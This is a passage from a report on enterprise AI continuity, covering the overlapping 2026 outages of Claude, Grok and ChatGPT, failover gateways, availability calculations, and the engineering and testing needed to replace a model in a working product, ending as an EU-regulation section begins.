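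Claude failed first, followed within minutes by SpaceXAI's Grok (many people still call the company xAI). OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex failed more than an hour later. The times and explanations in the table come from WIRED and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), which took them from the companies' status pages and statements.

| Service | Start (Pacific time) | End | The company's explanation |
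|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 6:25 am | 9:16 am | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 am | About 10:05 am | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 am | 8:17 or 9:55 am | A routing error |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three were affected at once for 93 minutes, assuming OpenAI's problems lasted at least until Claude recovered. OpenAI told WIRED that it had a fix in place by about 8:17, which would cut the overlap to 34 minutes. However, OpenAI did not declare the incident resolved until 9:55, according to a monitoring service's copy of its log (Pulsetic, *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946*, 2026). Xinhua describes the later errors as a separate disruption.

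The morning's outages are weaker evidence against automatic switching than they first appear. SpaceXAI reported outages on all of Grok's platforms, but Claude and OpenAI's services failed only in part. According to Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026), Anthropic's list of affected models included the Mythos, Fable and Opus families but not Sonnet, and by 8:25 only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were still failing. OpenAI's notices concerned ChatGPT and Codex and did not mention its API, so a company whose software switched from Claude to that API may have had little trouble. An employee who opened ChatGPT because Claude had stopped may have been unable to use it.

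Claude and Grok may have failed for the same reason. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* notes that Anthropic had agreed earlier in the year to rent computing capacity from SpaceXAI. The agreement and the timing make a shared cause likely, but Anthropic has not confirmed one. OpenAI's outage looks more like a coincidence, because it began over an hour later and OpenAI blamed its own routing.

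Simultaneous outages at several providers are rare. Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) called it unusual for all three services to go down together. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) used the word "unprecedented" for a morning in June 2024 when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity all had outages.

### One fault, many companies

The Amazon cloud outage of 20 October 2025 is a clearer example of a shared cause. Two automated programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region interfered with each other and deleted the internet address of a database service called DynamoDB. Other AWS services that relied on DynamoDB then failed too. AWS restored the address within about three hours, but the resulting faults lasted until the afternoon, more than 14 hours after the outage began. Perplexity went down, as did Snapchat and many other non-AI services.

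A Perplexity customer had no contract with AWS and may not have known that it depended on AWS. A company with two AI providers can also depend on AWS without knowing it. Its models might run in different places while its log-in system, database and the software that switches between the models all run in AWS's Northern Virginia region. If that region failed, the company would have no way to reach either model, even if both were working.

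OpenAI had a smaller problem of this kind on 23 July 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), one of its infrastructure suppliers was doing routine network maintenance when an automated system extended the work to devices it should have left alone. This cut connections into and out of one region and disrupted ChatGPT, the API and Codex. The supplier's automatic defences against malicious traffic then blocked legitimate traffic, and the last services recovered almost seven hours after the disruption began.

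To find out whether two providers are independent, an organisation therefore has to ask each one whose computers, networks and log-in services it uses. It may not get a full answer. OpenAI, for example, did not name the supplier in its own account of the July outage.

### How failover works

Many organisations send their applications' AI requests through a gateway, a program that can pass each request to any of several models. Some run their own gateway and others rent one. Suppose a company's gateway normally sends requests to Claude and keeps an OpenAI model as the backup.

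The gateway first has to detect the fault, which shows up as requests that return errors or take too long. It shouldn't switch at the first error, because a few requests fail even when the provider is working normally. Ganglani (2026), in *ChatGPT Down?*, recommends combining retries with a "circuit breaker". The gateway retries a failed request after a short, partly random delay, so that thousands of programs don't all retry at once. If failures continue, the circuit breaker stops sending requests to that provider for a while.

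The gateway's settings affect how long users wait during an outage. If the gateway makes three attempts and waits 20 seconds for each, a user waits a minute before the backup receives the question. With a circuit breaker that opens after ten failures, only the first few users have that wait. A breaker that opens after fewer failures would reduce the delay further, but would sometimes switch away from a provider that was working.

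Gateways can also misclassify faults. In June 2026, part of OpenAI's infrastructure failed and its servers rejected requests with error code 429, which normally means that a customer has sent too many. OpenAI explains that the servers had wrongly treated the requests as over the limit. A gateway that slows down on this code would have kept waiting when it should have switched. Checking the provider's status page is not a good alternative because notices can come late. On 3 September, OpenAI posted its first notice 15 minutes after the fault began. An ordinary gateway also counts a request as a success if the model returns a fluent but wrong answer.

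The gateway then selects a route, and the best one depends on how much has failed. On 21 July, Anthropic reported an incident under the title *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026) and resolved it in 48 minutes. Switching to another Claude model would probably have been enough that morning, without sending data to a second company. On 3 September, Claude Sonnet 5 would have worked for most of the outage, although WIRED reports that it too seemed to have brief problems shortly after 9 am.

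The gateway also needs rules for which data it may send to each provider. The hypothetical insurer from earlier, for example, could let its gateway send marketing text to any provider but medical records only to one that its data-protection officer had approved. Once someone has written such a rule, the gateway can apply it automatically. Without one, it might send confidential records to an unapproved company within seconds of an outage.

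The request then needs translating, because providers accept different settings and use different formats for instructions, images and tools (functions that a model can call, such as a database search). A gateway can convert the formats and remove a setting that the second model would reject. It can't supply a file stored only with the first provider, or run a fine-tuned model that the second provider doesn't have. Converting the request also doesn't ensure that a prompt written for Claude will get equally good answers from an OpenAI model, so the organisation has to test this in advance.

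Half-finished agent tasks are the hardest to switch to a second provider. If a chatbot fails while answering a question, the gateway can send the question again. But an agent may already have changed files, sent emails or ordered payments when its model stops responding. For example, the insurer's agent might tell the bank to pay a claim, then lose its connection before recording the bank's confirmation. A second model that takes over from the agent's notes will find no record of the payment and may order another one.

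Engineers can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number and having the payment system ignore any payment whose number it has already processed. They can also save the agent's progress after every step, so that the new model starts from the last completed step. Both methods belong in the application and the systems it controls, because a gateway handles only messages to and from the model. Even with good records, the second model may lack some context, because some providers return a model's intermediate reasoning in an encrypted form that a rival's model cannot read. For a task with serious consequences, it may be safer to stop the agent and ask a person to check what it has done.

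Finally, the gateway needs a rule for when to return to the first provider. Returning at the first sign of recovery can expose users to a second failure. On 25 July 2026, OpenAI fixed a faulty configuration at about 2:50 am, but a bug let an automated system install it again, and errors resumed 94 minutes later (OpenAI, 2026). A customer that had waited an hour before returning would still have experienced the second failure.

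A well-configured gateway first sends a small share of requests, perhaps 5%, to the recovered provider and increases the share if they succeed. Long agent tasks can finish on the backup. Some engineers prefer a person to approve the return, because automatic switching can go wrong. During the October 2025 outage, AWS's automatic checks kept removing working equipment from service and putting it back, until engineers turned the mechanism off. Users may also have work to do. After the September outage, OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex from a phone might need to pair the device again.

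| Step | What a gateway can do | What it leaves to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | Count errors and slow answers | Notice answers that are wrong |
| Choose a route | Follow a list of permitted models | Approve suppliers and decide which data each may receive |
| Translate the request | Convert formats and settings | Adapt prompts, copy stored files, replace fine-tuned models |
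| Continue an agent's task | Pass on the conversation so far | Prevent repeated actions and save progress |
| Return | Send back a growing share of requests | Decide how long to wait |

A gateway also creates a risk, since every application fails if the gateway does. It often holds the keys to all the organisation's AI accounts, which makes it attractive to thieves. An organisation can reduce the risk of failure by running copies of the gateway in two regions, or by letting its most important applications call a provider directly when the gateway doesn't respond.

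Using several models doesn't mean that a company is ready to switch between them. A chart in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) shows the share of enterprises running three or more families of AI models rising from 68% to 81%. But a company might use one family for code, another for its chatbot and a third for translation, with no backup for any of them. Ticong suggests that teams rehearse by temporarily removing the main model from a workflow. Staff should be able to finish the same task without asking for new access, rebuilding their prompts or waiting for engineers.

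### How much availability a second provider adds

Suppose two providers are each available 99.5% of the time. Each is then down for about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at once 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025%, of the time, which is about 13 minutes a year. Adding the second provider would therefore remove more than 99% of the downtime, as long as failover always worked instantly.

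A shared fault changes the result dramatically. Write *s* for the fraction of the year in which a shared fault stops both providers, and *p* for the chance that a provider is down through a fault of its own the rest of the time. Both are then down for a fraction

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*²

of the year. Let *s* be 0.1% and keep each provider's total downtime at 0.5%, so that *p* is about 0.4%. The shared fault contributes 8.8 hours and coincidence adds only about 8 minutes. The joint downtime is nearly 9 hours, some 40 times as long as before, although neither provider has become any less reliable.

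A third independent provider would cut the 13 minutes to about four seconds, but would not protect against a fault that all three shared. Failed switches matter much more, because if one in ten fails, the organisation is without service for a tenth of its main provider's 44 hours of downtime, or more than four hours a year. Most organisations would gain more from rehearsing the switch to their second provider than from adding a third.

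The September outage is much less surprising if the Memphis failure stopped both Claude and Grok, because only two separate faults then had to coincide. Two independent services, each available 99.5% of the time, would accumulate 34 minutes of joint downtime in about two and a half years. Three would take about 500 years. The comparison is rough because status pages also record partial outages, which are more common than complete ones, and because outages may cluster in working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers make changes.

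### Whether the second provider has room

The availability calculation assumes that the backup can handle the extra work. It usually can for one small customer, but when a large provider fails, many customers look for a replacement at once, and the backup may not have enough capacity for them all.

If a provider that serves a fraction *d* of all demand goes down, the others have to increase their output by *d* / (1 − *d*) to replace it. For a provider with 40% of demand, that is 40 / 60, or about 67%. If the others can increase their output by only 20%, they can serve 72% of total demand. If they also serve their existing customers first, they can accept only 30% of the failed provider's requests.

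Retries make the shortage worse, because a program that retries each failed request three times can send four times its usual traffic to a service that is already full. A provider can also overload part of its own service. On 14 July 2026, OpenAI accidentally sent ChatGPT web traffic to too small a part of its capacity, and some users saw errors for about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026).

An organisation whose requests can't wait in a queue can buy reserved capacity, which a provider keeps for it at a fixed price whether it is used or not. Windsurf lacked this with its second host in 2025. A cheaper precaution is to send perhaps a tenth of ordinary requests to the backup all year. This gives the account a history that may justify higher usage limits, and engineers quickly notice when a change breaks the connection. If the backup still can't handle everything, the gateway can serve urgent requests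 and hold back the rest.

Some work can wait. The insurer's claims reader receives 2,000 documents in a working day, so a three-hour outage in an eight-hour day would delay about 750 of them. The system could read these overnight, and managers tolerate four weeks of downtime. None of the insurer's three uses needs automatic failover. A voice assistant that answered customers at the roadside after an accident would need it, because it could be down for a few minutes at most.

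### Three backups compared

An organisation can back up its model with the same model on another host, a rival's model, or a downloadable model running on its own computers. The table assumes that the organisation has already prepared and tested the backup.

| What goes wrong | Same model, another host | A rival's model | Downloaded model, in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host or data centre fails | Works | Works, if it runs elsewhere | Works |
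| The developer's own service fails | Usually works | Works | Works |
| A cloud region that both services need fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| The developer retires the model | Works only until the other host's retirement date | Works | Works |
| The provider cuts off the customer | Sometimes works | Works | Works |
| A government makes the provider suspend the model | Fails | Usually works | Works |
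| A government orders the customer to drop the provider | Fails | Works | Works, if another developer made it |
| Many customers switch at once | Works with enough reserved capacity | Works with enough reserved capacity | Works, up to the limit of the organisation's own computers |

The same model on another host is the easiest backup to maintain, because the prompts and tests stay the same. It would probably have helped during the 3 September outage. Anthropic's notices covered its own website, API and coding tools, and WIRED found that AWS had reported no outage that day, so Claude on Amazon Bedrock was probably still working. But this backup protects mainly against technical faults. When the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 in June, the model became unavailable on every host.

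OpenAI's customers gained more of these routes in spring 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement and OpenAI's models also went on sale through Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft had long been the only large cloud company to sell OpenAI's main models. A customer with both routes ready might have avoided an outage like the one on 23 July, provided the second route did not rely on the supplier whose network failed. Before relying on such a backup, the customer should check that the second cloud offers the exact model it uses, in a region where it may process its data.

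A rival provider's model covers almost everything in the table, including the loss of the whole provider, so most plans for a stressed exit depend on one. But the organisation then has to maintain two sets of prompts, contracts and approvals. Both providers may also rent computers from the same company, as the connection between Anthropic and SpaceXAI shows.

A downloaded model covers the most cases, though there are security objections to such models. It keeps working without any outside AI company, and no other customer can use up its capacity. But the organisation has to prevent and repair its own outages, and a small team may struggle to reach even 99.5% availability. A downloaded model also tends to be less capable than the best rented ones, so it suits a reduced service. During an outage, the roadside assistant might only take the caller's location and send for a tow truck, leaving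 questions about cover until the main model returns.

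## Replacing the model inside a working product

A gateway can send requests to a second model within seconds, but it can't check whether the product works as well with that model. Companies that have permanently replaced a model say that testing this and fixing any problems usually takes weeks. Most of the evidence comes from an October 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, described in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026).

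### What the October survey measured

VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. It asked whether their company had replaced the model in a production system (one that customers or staff already use) in the past 12 months while keeping the application around it. Of respondents, 47% said yes, and the percentages in the table are shares of that group.

| Answer | Share of companies that replaced a model |
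|---|---|
| Almost no extra engineering | 13% |
| At least a few weeks of extra engineering | 70% |
| More than a month (included in the 70%) | 36% |
| New model performed as well or better | 55% |
| Performance fell, and the company reworked the application or went back | 45% |

These figures are rough. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* describes respondents to the June surveys in the same series as self-selected. People who volunteer for a survey about AI probably use it more than most, so the 47% may be too high for companies in general. The samples are also small. In the August survey, 162 companies named their main platform for running agents, according to Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026). If October's survey was about as large, around 76 respondents had replaced a model, and chance alone could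 move the 70% by ten points in either direction.

The survey did not ask why companies changed models, but most of them probably chose to. Marshall mentions lower prices as one reason, and a company that went back to its original model must still have had access to it. Its customers could keep using the old version while engineers spent a month on the new one. In a stressed exit, the same month of work would mean a month of reduced service, and the company could not return to the old model. However, a company that has just lost its provider might accept a slightly worse product than one with no deadline would, and so be running again sooner than the survey suggests.

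### Finding every use of the old model

To replace a model, an organisation first lists where it uses the old one. Kim (2026) found in *When the Model Retires* that engineers often have to search the source code for these uses. Kim studied changes to open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. He collected 22,555 changes that mentioned retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, matched 5,139 of them to a particular retirement, and had two people check a sample of 300 by hand. In 94% of the migrations, programmers had to edit source code because they had written the model's name directly into it. In 26%, they had to change the name in three or more files.

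An inventory also needs to cover keys, fine-tuned models, files stored with the provider, and suppliers' products that call the model. It should name a person responsible for each use. Kim found several projects whose developers learned of a model's retirement only when requests began to fail. Kim also notes that a warning email may go to a contractor who created the account and has since left.

Kim estimates that 82% of migrations came after the provider had shut the model down, with a median delay of 39 days across all migrations. The applications were not necessarily broken in the meantime. Of the late changes they judged genuine, the checkers classed 40% as repairs to a live product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying up. Many projects on GitHub also have no paying customers, so their developers can wait.

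A longer warning seems to help. After Anthropic's notices of two to four months, 89% of migrations were late, compared with 13% after OpenAI's one-year notice that it would close its Assistants API. Kim cautions that leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged people to plan. Previous experience of a retirement made no visible difference, since in the 85 projects that went through at least two, 73% of migrations were late the first time and 73% were late afterwards.

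In about 8% of genuine migrations, the application hid the failure from its users because its error-handling code returned an empty result or a plausible answer when the model was missing. One application for identifying dog breeds kept replying "Golden Retriever". An organisation that relies on error alarms to find forgotten uses of a model would miss cases like this.

The amount of code that programmers changed depended on what they had built:

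| Type of application | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agents that use tools | 5 | 63 |
| Search over stored documents | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

The estimates of six lines of code and weeks of engineering differ because Kim and VentureBeat were measuring different things. Only 8% of the GitHub migrations that named a new model went to a different provider, and only 4.5% of all the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. Programmers mostly just replaced one model name with another. A company whose customers depend on the product also has to check the answers and fix what has got worse, which probably takes up most of the weeks.

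### Whether the old prompts still work

Experiments on moving prompts between models seem to contradict one another, partly because they use different baselines. Some compare the new model's results on the old prompt with the old model's results, while others compare them with what the new model could achieve with a prompt written for it. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for both. It tests prompts for GPT-4o on OpenAI's stronger o3 and on Meta's weaker Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download, first unchanged and then after another model has adapted them to each. The table shows the percentage of programming problems solved at the first attempt.

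| New model and task | GPT-4o before the move | New model, old prompt | New model, adapted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, short problems | 91.1 | 92.3 | 97.2 |
| o3, competition problems | 5.5 | 48.6 | 56.4 |
| Llama, short problems | 91.1 | 68.7 | 79.9 |
| Llama, competition problems | 5.5 | 20.2 | 23.8 |

A team moving from GPT-4o to o3 could have kept its prompt and still scored higher on both tasks, though several points lower than with an adapted prompt. A team moving to Llama would have lost 22 points on the short problems and recovered only half of them by adapting the prompt. Voluntary replacements tend to resemble the move to o3, but a forced one may resemble the move to Llama, especially if the backup is a small model on the organisation's own computers. All three models are old, so the pattern matters more than the exact scores.

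Prompts tuned closely to one model can also make another perform worse. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* tested 49 combinations of a prompt and a model it was not written for. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) moved prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 to Llama and GPT-4.1. Most still helped, though by less, while a few did worse than the simple prompt the tuning had started from. The early, plain version of a prompt is therefore worth keeping, because it may suit a new model better than the tuned one.

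The clearest evidence on how much work switching models takes comes from Amazon, where a model reads product listings and extracts details such as a laptop's screen size. In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026) used 128,000 labelled examples to compare three ways of moving the prompt to a new model. They scored each by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when the model gives wrong details or misses details. With Nova Lite, one of Amazon's own models, the old prompt scored 75.1, a version rewritten by experts scored 76.6, and a version adapted automatically by software scored 76.5.

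Rewriting a prompt by hand took about 60 person-days per model, while the automatic method took two days of human oversight and between one and six days in total. The figure of 60 is the same for all five models, so it looks more like an estimate than a measurement. The times for the automatic method also exclude governance review and product release. Sixty days of expert work for a gain of 1.5 points would be hard to justify in an emergency, so an organisation that had just lost its provider could reasonably start with the old prompt and improve it later.

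Adapting a prompt can also make a product more expensive to run. With Claude 4 Sonnet, Amazon's automatic method raised the score from 76.9 to 77.5 but more than tripled the cost of each request, from 5 to 16 cents.

### Output formats and tools

A new model may give good answers to an existing prompt, but in a format that another program can't read. Many applications ask the model for structured output, such as a form with named fields, and one missing bracket can make the whole answer unusable. Venkataraman and colleagues found that the part of a prompt that explains the task usually carries over to a new model, but the parts that specify the format need more work.

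Verint, which makes software for customer-service centres, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku, the Anthropic model that answered questions in a product handling 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company chose a successor from 11 models. Verint ruled out two open-weight models from OpenAI early because they could not reliably produce XML, the format with labelled fields that the product needed. Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a similar problem, but adding examples of correct output to the prompt quickly solved it.

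Verint checked the format of answers before it measured their quality. This order saves work because ordinary software can test thousands of answers for valid XML with almost no effort, whereas judging whether an answer is true takes far more.

Examples in the prompt don't always solve the problem. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the examples in prompts for six models as far as possible, then tried each prompt on the other five. The shortened prompt for Google's Gemma 2 worked on all five other models, which followed the required constraints 96.7% of the time on average, but the one for Qwen 2.5 didn't work on any other model. Shortening a prompt makes each request cheaper, but it can apparently remove details that only other models need.

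Agents add a further difficulty because they act through tools, and the harness specifies how they use them. Several teams have automatically tuned a harness for one model and then run other models in the same harness. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a harness tuned for GPT-5.3-Codex raised the scores of six other models on command-line tasks by between 4 and 23 percentage points compared with their usual set-up. In *Harness^2* (2026), a harness tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the coding score of the Chinese model GLM-5 by 17 points, but that of Claude Opus 4.8 by less than three. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) and *AutoSaddler* (2026) also report gains when a tuned harness is used with a different model.

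*VERSE* (2026), by contrast, found that the average benefit across ten harnesses was close to zero after a change of model. Each of these papers presents its own tuning method, which gives the researchers a reason to show that the results carry over, so a negative finding about a paper's own method deserves some weight. *VERSE* also suggests why the results differ. One harness that did carry over gave the model a proper editing tool, so that it no longer had to pass its edits through the command line, where a stray quotation mark can ruin them. That helps any model, whereas instructions that correct one model's recurring mistakes don't help a model that makes different ones.

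A harness that works with a new model usually still needs more tuning. *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026) moved a harness for financial research from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to two other models. Used unchanged, it raised GPT-4o mini's score by about 4 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by about 5. Tuning it again for each model added another 7.3 and 2.5 points respectively. But after the same number of tuning rounds, starting from the old harness scored only about one point higher than starting from scratch. The old harness is therefore most useful in the first days after a switch, before engineers have had time for tuning.

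An agent that works over many sessions leaves notes and past conversations that its successor can read. According to *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a weaker model generally did better with a stronger model's history than with its own. This is a good reason to export an agent's records before an account closes. Engineers should also test a replacement with the inherited records, since a test with a blank history could give a different result.

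### Fine-tuned models and stored embeddings

Prompts can at least be tried on a new model the same day. A fine-tuned model has to be trained again, and the payments company PayPal has grown wary of this. Ren Zhang, its head of AI product, told a VentureBeat event that PayPal had changed the model in an application "many times". During internal testing of an agent that helps shoppers find and buy products, before customers had used it, the company moved to a smaller, faster model and fine-tuned it, but accuracy did not improve enough.

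PayPal later decided to fine-tune less, because the work needs a specialist team and has to be repeated for each new model. It now also uses models without fine-tuning them. A company that fine-tunes less gives up some accuracy on its own tasks but can leave its provider more easily. A company that does fine-tune should store its training examples outside the provider's systems, along with a record of the training settings and test results.

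Applications that search documents may also have to rebuild their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts about similar things have similar numbers. The company splits its documents into passages, converts each one with an embedding model, and stores the results. When a user asks a question, the same embedding model converts it, and the software looks for passages with similar numbers. It then gives those passages, as ordinary text, to a language model, which writes the answer.

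If the company replaces only the language model, it can keep its stored embeddings, because the language model doesn't use them. If it changes the embedding model, it has to rebuild them. Different embedding models represent meaning differently and often produce lists of numbers of different lengths, so comparing a question embedded by one model with passages embedded by another gives meaningless results.

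If the provider that made the stored numbers is gone, the company can't convert new questions and the search stops working, even though the numbers are still in its own database. A company with five million passages would need about three and a half days to rebuild using a new service that converts 1,000 a minute, provided that it has kept the original text. It can use a plain keyword search in the meantime. Running a downloadable embedding model in-house avoids the problem, and such a model needs much less computing power than a large language model.

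### How many cases a regression test needs

Small tests often miss a real decline. Suppose the old model gets 95% of cases right and the new one 92%. For the claims reader in the earlier example of the insurer, with 2,000 documents a day, this would mean 60 more mistakes every day. The insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, which statisticians call 80% power. It also accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the two models are in fact equally good. If it tests each model on a separate random set of cases, the number it needs for each is

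*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) / (0.95 − 0.92)²

or about 1,050. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. With 100 cases per model, the insurer would detect the fall only about one time in seven, so a small test that finds "no significant difference" is hardly reassuring.

The insurer can usually manage with fewer cases by giving both models the same ones. A case that both models get right, or both get wrong, reveals nothing about which is better. Only the cases on which they disagree matter, and there may be few of these. Imagine the results for 1,000 documents:

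| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 910 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 10 | 40 |

The old model is right 950 times and the new one 920 times, as before. Write *b* for the share of cases that only the old model gets right (4%) and *c* for the share that only the new one gets right (1%). The number of cases needed is then roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*b* + *c*) / (*b* − *c*)²

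or about 435, and each of them serves for both models. The saving comes from the fact that the two models tend to find the same documents difficult. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on 12% of cases, and the insurer would need about 1,060.

Both calculations depend on knowing which answers are right. Companies often use another AI model to grade answers because people are slow and expensive, but these models make mistakes. Casey and colleagues had three people grade 146 answers and compared their grades with those from several AI models. On Verint's own questions, the best model marked about 90% of the correct answers as correct, but also 38% of the wrong ones.

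A judge like that makes the difference between two models look smaller. When one more answer in a hundred is wrong, the judge's score falls by only 0.90 − 0.38, or about half a point. The insurer's three-point fall would look like a fall of 1.6 points, and the insurer would need about 7,000 separate cases per model, instead of 1,050, to detect it. The 38% is also uncertain because it was estimated from few wrong answers. Verint allowed for the judge's errors in its statistics and rejected any candidate it could not confidently call better than the old model. With only 51 questions of its own, it could conclude that Qwen3-32B answered more of them correctly than Claude 3 Haiku, but the improvement might have been anything from 4 to 16 points.

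An average can also hide worse results on particular questions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model every question 50 times because its answers can vary. In upgrades that raised the average by as much as 7.3 points, the newer model did reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions. The same can happen when only the prompt changes. In the *Surrogate Fidelity* experiment that found an average loss of 1.4%, about one answer in ten changed.

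So the insurer should check which cases changed as well as how many. A new model that reads typed invoices better and handwritten medical notes worse might score higher on average and still cause more wrong payments. Rare but serious cases need their own test set, since a random sample of 435 documents may contain only two or three of them.

### Approval and gradual release

Verint vetted candidate models before testing them. A model had to pass checks on bias, privacy, compliance and licensing, cost no more than a set limit, and be available in every region where Verint had customers. These checks eliminated many models that might have answered questions well. Vetting first makes sense when there is plenty of time, but in a stressed exit an organisation would do better to run the security review and the tests at the same time. It would then have to remove confidential details from the test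 cases, since the new supplier would not yet have approval to receive them.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the most accurate answers in the tests, but it was in the highest price band and was available in only one of the four overseas regions that Verint lists for its finalists. Verint made Qwen3-32B the main replacement because it was cheaper and available in all four. Qwen3-32B could not process files, so Verint chose Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for that. Verint therefore replaced one retired model with two, each with its own tests and future retirement date. Approval can take far longer in government, as in the Pentagon's months of work on its classified systems.

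After approval, a careful company releases the new model gradually. It may first run the model on real requests without showing anyone the answers. It then gives the model a small share of the work and increases that share if nothing goes wrong. Customers of Tetrate, which sells software that picks a model for each request, begin with a single team. They extend automatic selection to everyone only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen, according to co-founder Varun Talwar.

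Releasing a new model gradually takes time and requires the old model. If the insurer sent the new model 5% of its 2,000 daily documents, it would process 100 a day. Even if a handler checked every one, it would take between one and two weeks to reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 92%. The old model would have to do the rest of the work and take over again if the new one performed poorly. An organisation that has lost its provider has neither the time nor the old model, but it can still limit the harm by starting with the least important work and having people check more of the results at first.

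### Whether models are becoming interchangeable

Some people in the industry think all this is becoming less necessary. TechTarget's *The operational reality of enterprise AI* calls the model "essentially a commodity" and the easiest part of a project. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, expects companies to see "the most severely different results" when they change the harness. He thinks the choice among the best current models matters less, because they are all very good. Box therefore tests models and harnesses together.

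Some evidence suggests that models are also becoming less sensitive to the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores on a test of software repairs. The 2024 model GPT-4o solved 23% of the problems in one harness and 39% in another. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73% to 78%, even though they came from two versions of the model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its own model, describes tests in eight set-ups, including Claude Code and Codex, and concludes that the model's abilities did not depend on any of them. DeepSeek has an interest in this conclusion, because it gains customers if its model fits easily into software built for its rivals' models. But that also gives it a good reason to train the model to work anywhere, so the claim is plausible.

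Verint's experience also supports this view. The company moved a busy product from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to models from Alibaba and Amazon, and the original prompt, written for Claude, did about as well as any new version it tried. But Claude 3 Haiku was about two years old and one of Anthropic's smallest models, so newer models could lose some performance in the switch and still beat it. A company using the best model available today doesn't have that margin.

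Some argue that coding agents can do the tedious part of a migration in hours. In Kim's data, 43% of the changes listed an AI coding assistant as a co-author, and Amazon's software adapted prompts about as well as experts did. This could save days for a fine-tuned application with almost 700 new lines. But most of the GitHub migrations needed only a few lines, and writing those was never the hard part. A coding agent can also write and run regression tests, but someone still has to decide which answers are right and how many mistakes are acceptable. Nor can it speed up a review by a committee that meets once a month. An organisation may also lose its coding agent along with its provider, as the Pentagon's developers did.

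The VentureBeat survey suggests that easy replacement is not yet normal. In October 2026, only 13% of the companies that had changed models had found it almost effortless, even though companies already had very capable coding agents. The share that had to rework the application or go back to the old model did not change significantly from September, but one month is too short to show a trend.

Even if models become interchangeable, the software around them may not. Many companies build their agents with a model provider's tools. In VentureBeat's August survey, a third of the companies that named a main platform for building agents chose OpenAI's. Of the companies that used OpenAI's tools, 69% had made them their main platform, compared with 38% for Anthropic's. A company whose agents run on OpenAI's platform might need months to rebuild them elsewhere, even if another model would do the job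 equally well. Messer, an entrepreneur who sells AI products, compares this with the position of Oracle's customers, who spent years writing business rules in a language that worked only on Oracle's databases.

Sellers often quote surveys to show how bad lock-in is. Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, reports that 66% of respondents had tried to move between AI platforms and that only 42% of those had a smooth transition. The trade publication Pipeline repeats both figures, but they come from the same survey. The remaining 58% combines attempts that failed with attempts that took much more effort than expected. An "AI platform" may also include much more than a model, so the survey does not measure the same thing as VentureBeat's.

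Dataiku, which sells a platform for managing AI from several suppliers, commissioned a Harris Poll of 600 chief information officers, 81% of whom expected to rely on two or more model providers in 2026. Messer's essay gives the same figure for the share of companies that already run three or more families of models. The two figures measure different things, so neither confirms the other. Messer's chart is credited to him, but its data may come from a survey by the investment firm a16z. That survey, described in a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, found that 78% of chief information officers had OpenAI's models in production and 44% had Anthropic's, so at least 22% had both.

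None of these surveys asked whether a company could move a particular product from one provider to another, or how long it would take. Peter Leeb, a sales executive at the AI company Veritone, addresses this more directly in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI requires flexible orchestration over risky model lock-in*. He writes that Veritone has replaced models in customers' live workflows hundreds of times, mostly specialised ones for jobs such as speech recognition and translation. Leeb is advertising his company's product and gives no failure rate. But he attributes the ability to switch to constant testing on the customer's own data, and a company can start building a test set from its own data long before it has a reason to switch.

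## EU rules on exit plans and switching rights

Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU to keep tested plans for leaving the technology suppliers behind their most important work. Companies outside finance can decide for themselves whether to prepare for losing their AI model. The EU's Data Act gives customers in every industry a right to switch between cloud services. Neither law has special exit rules for AI models, so firms have to work out how the general rules apply.

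### When a loan tool becomes critical

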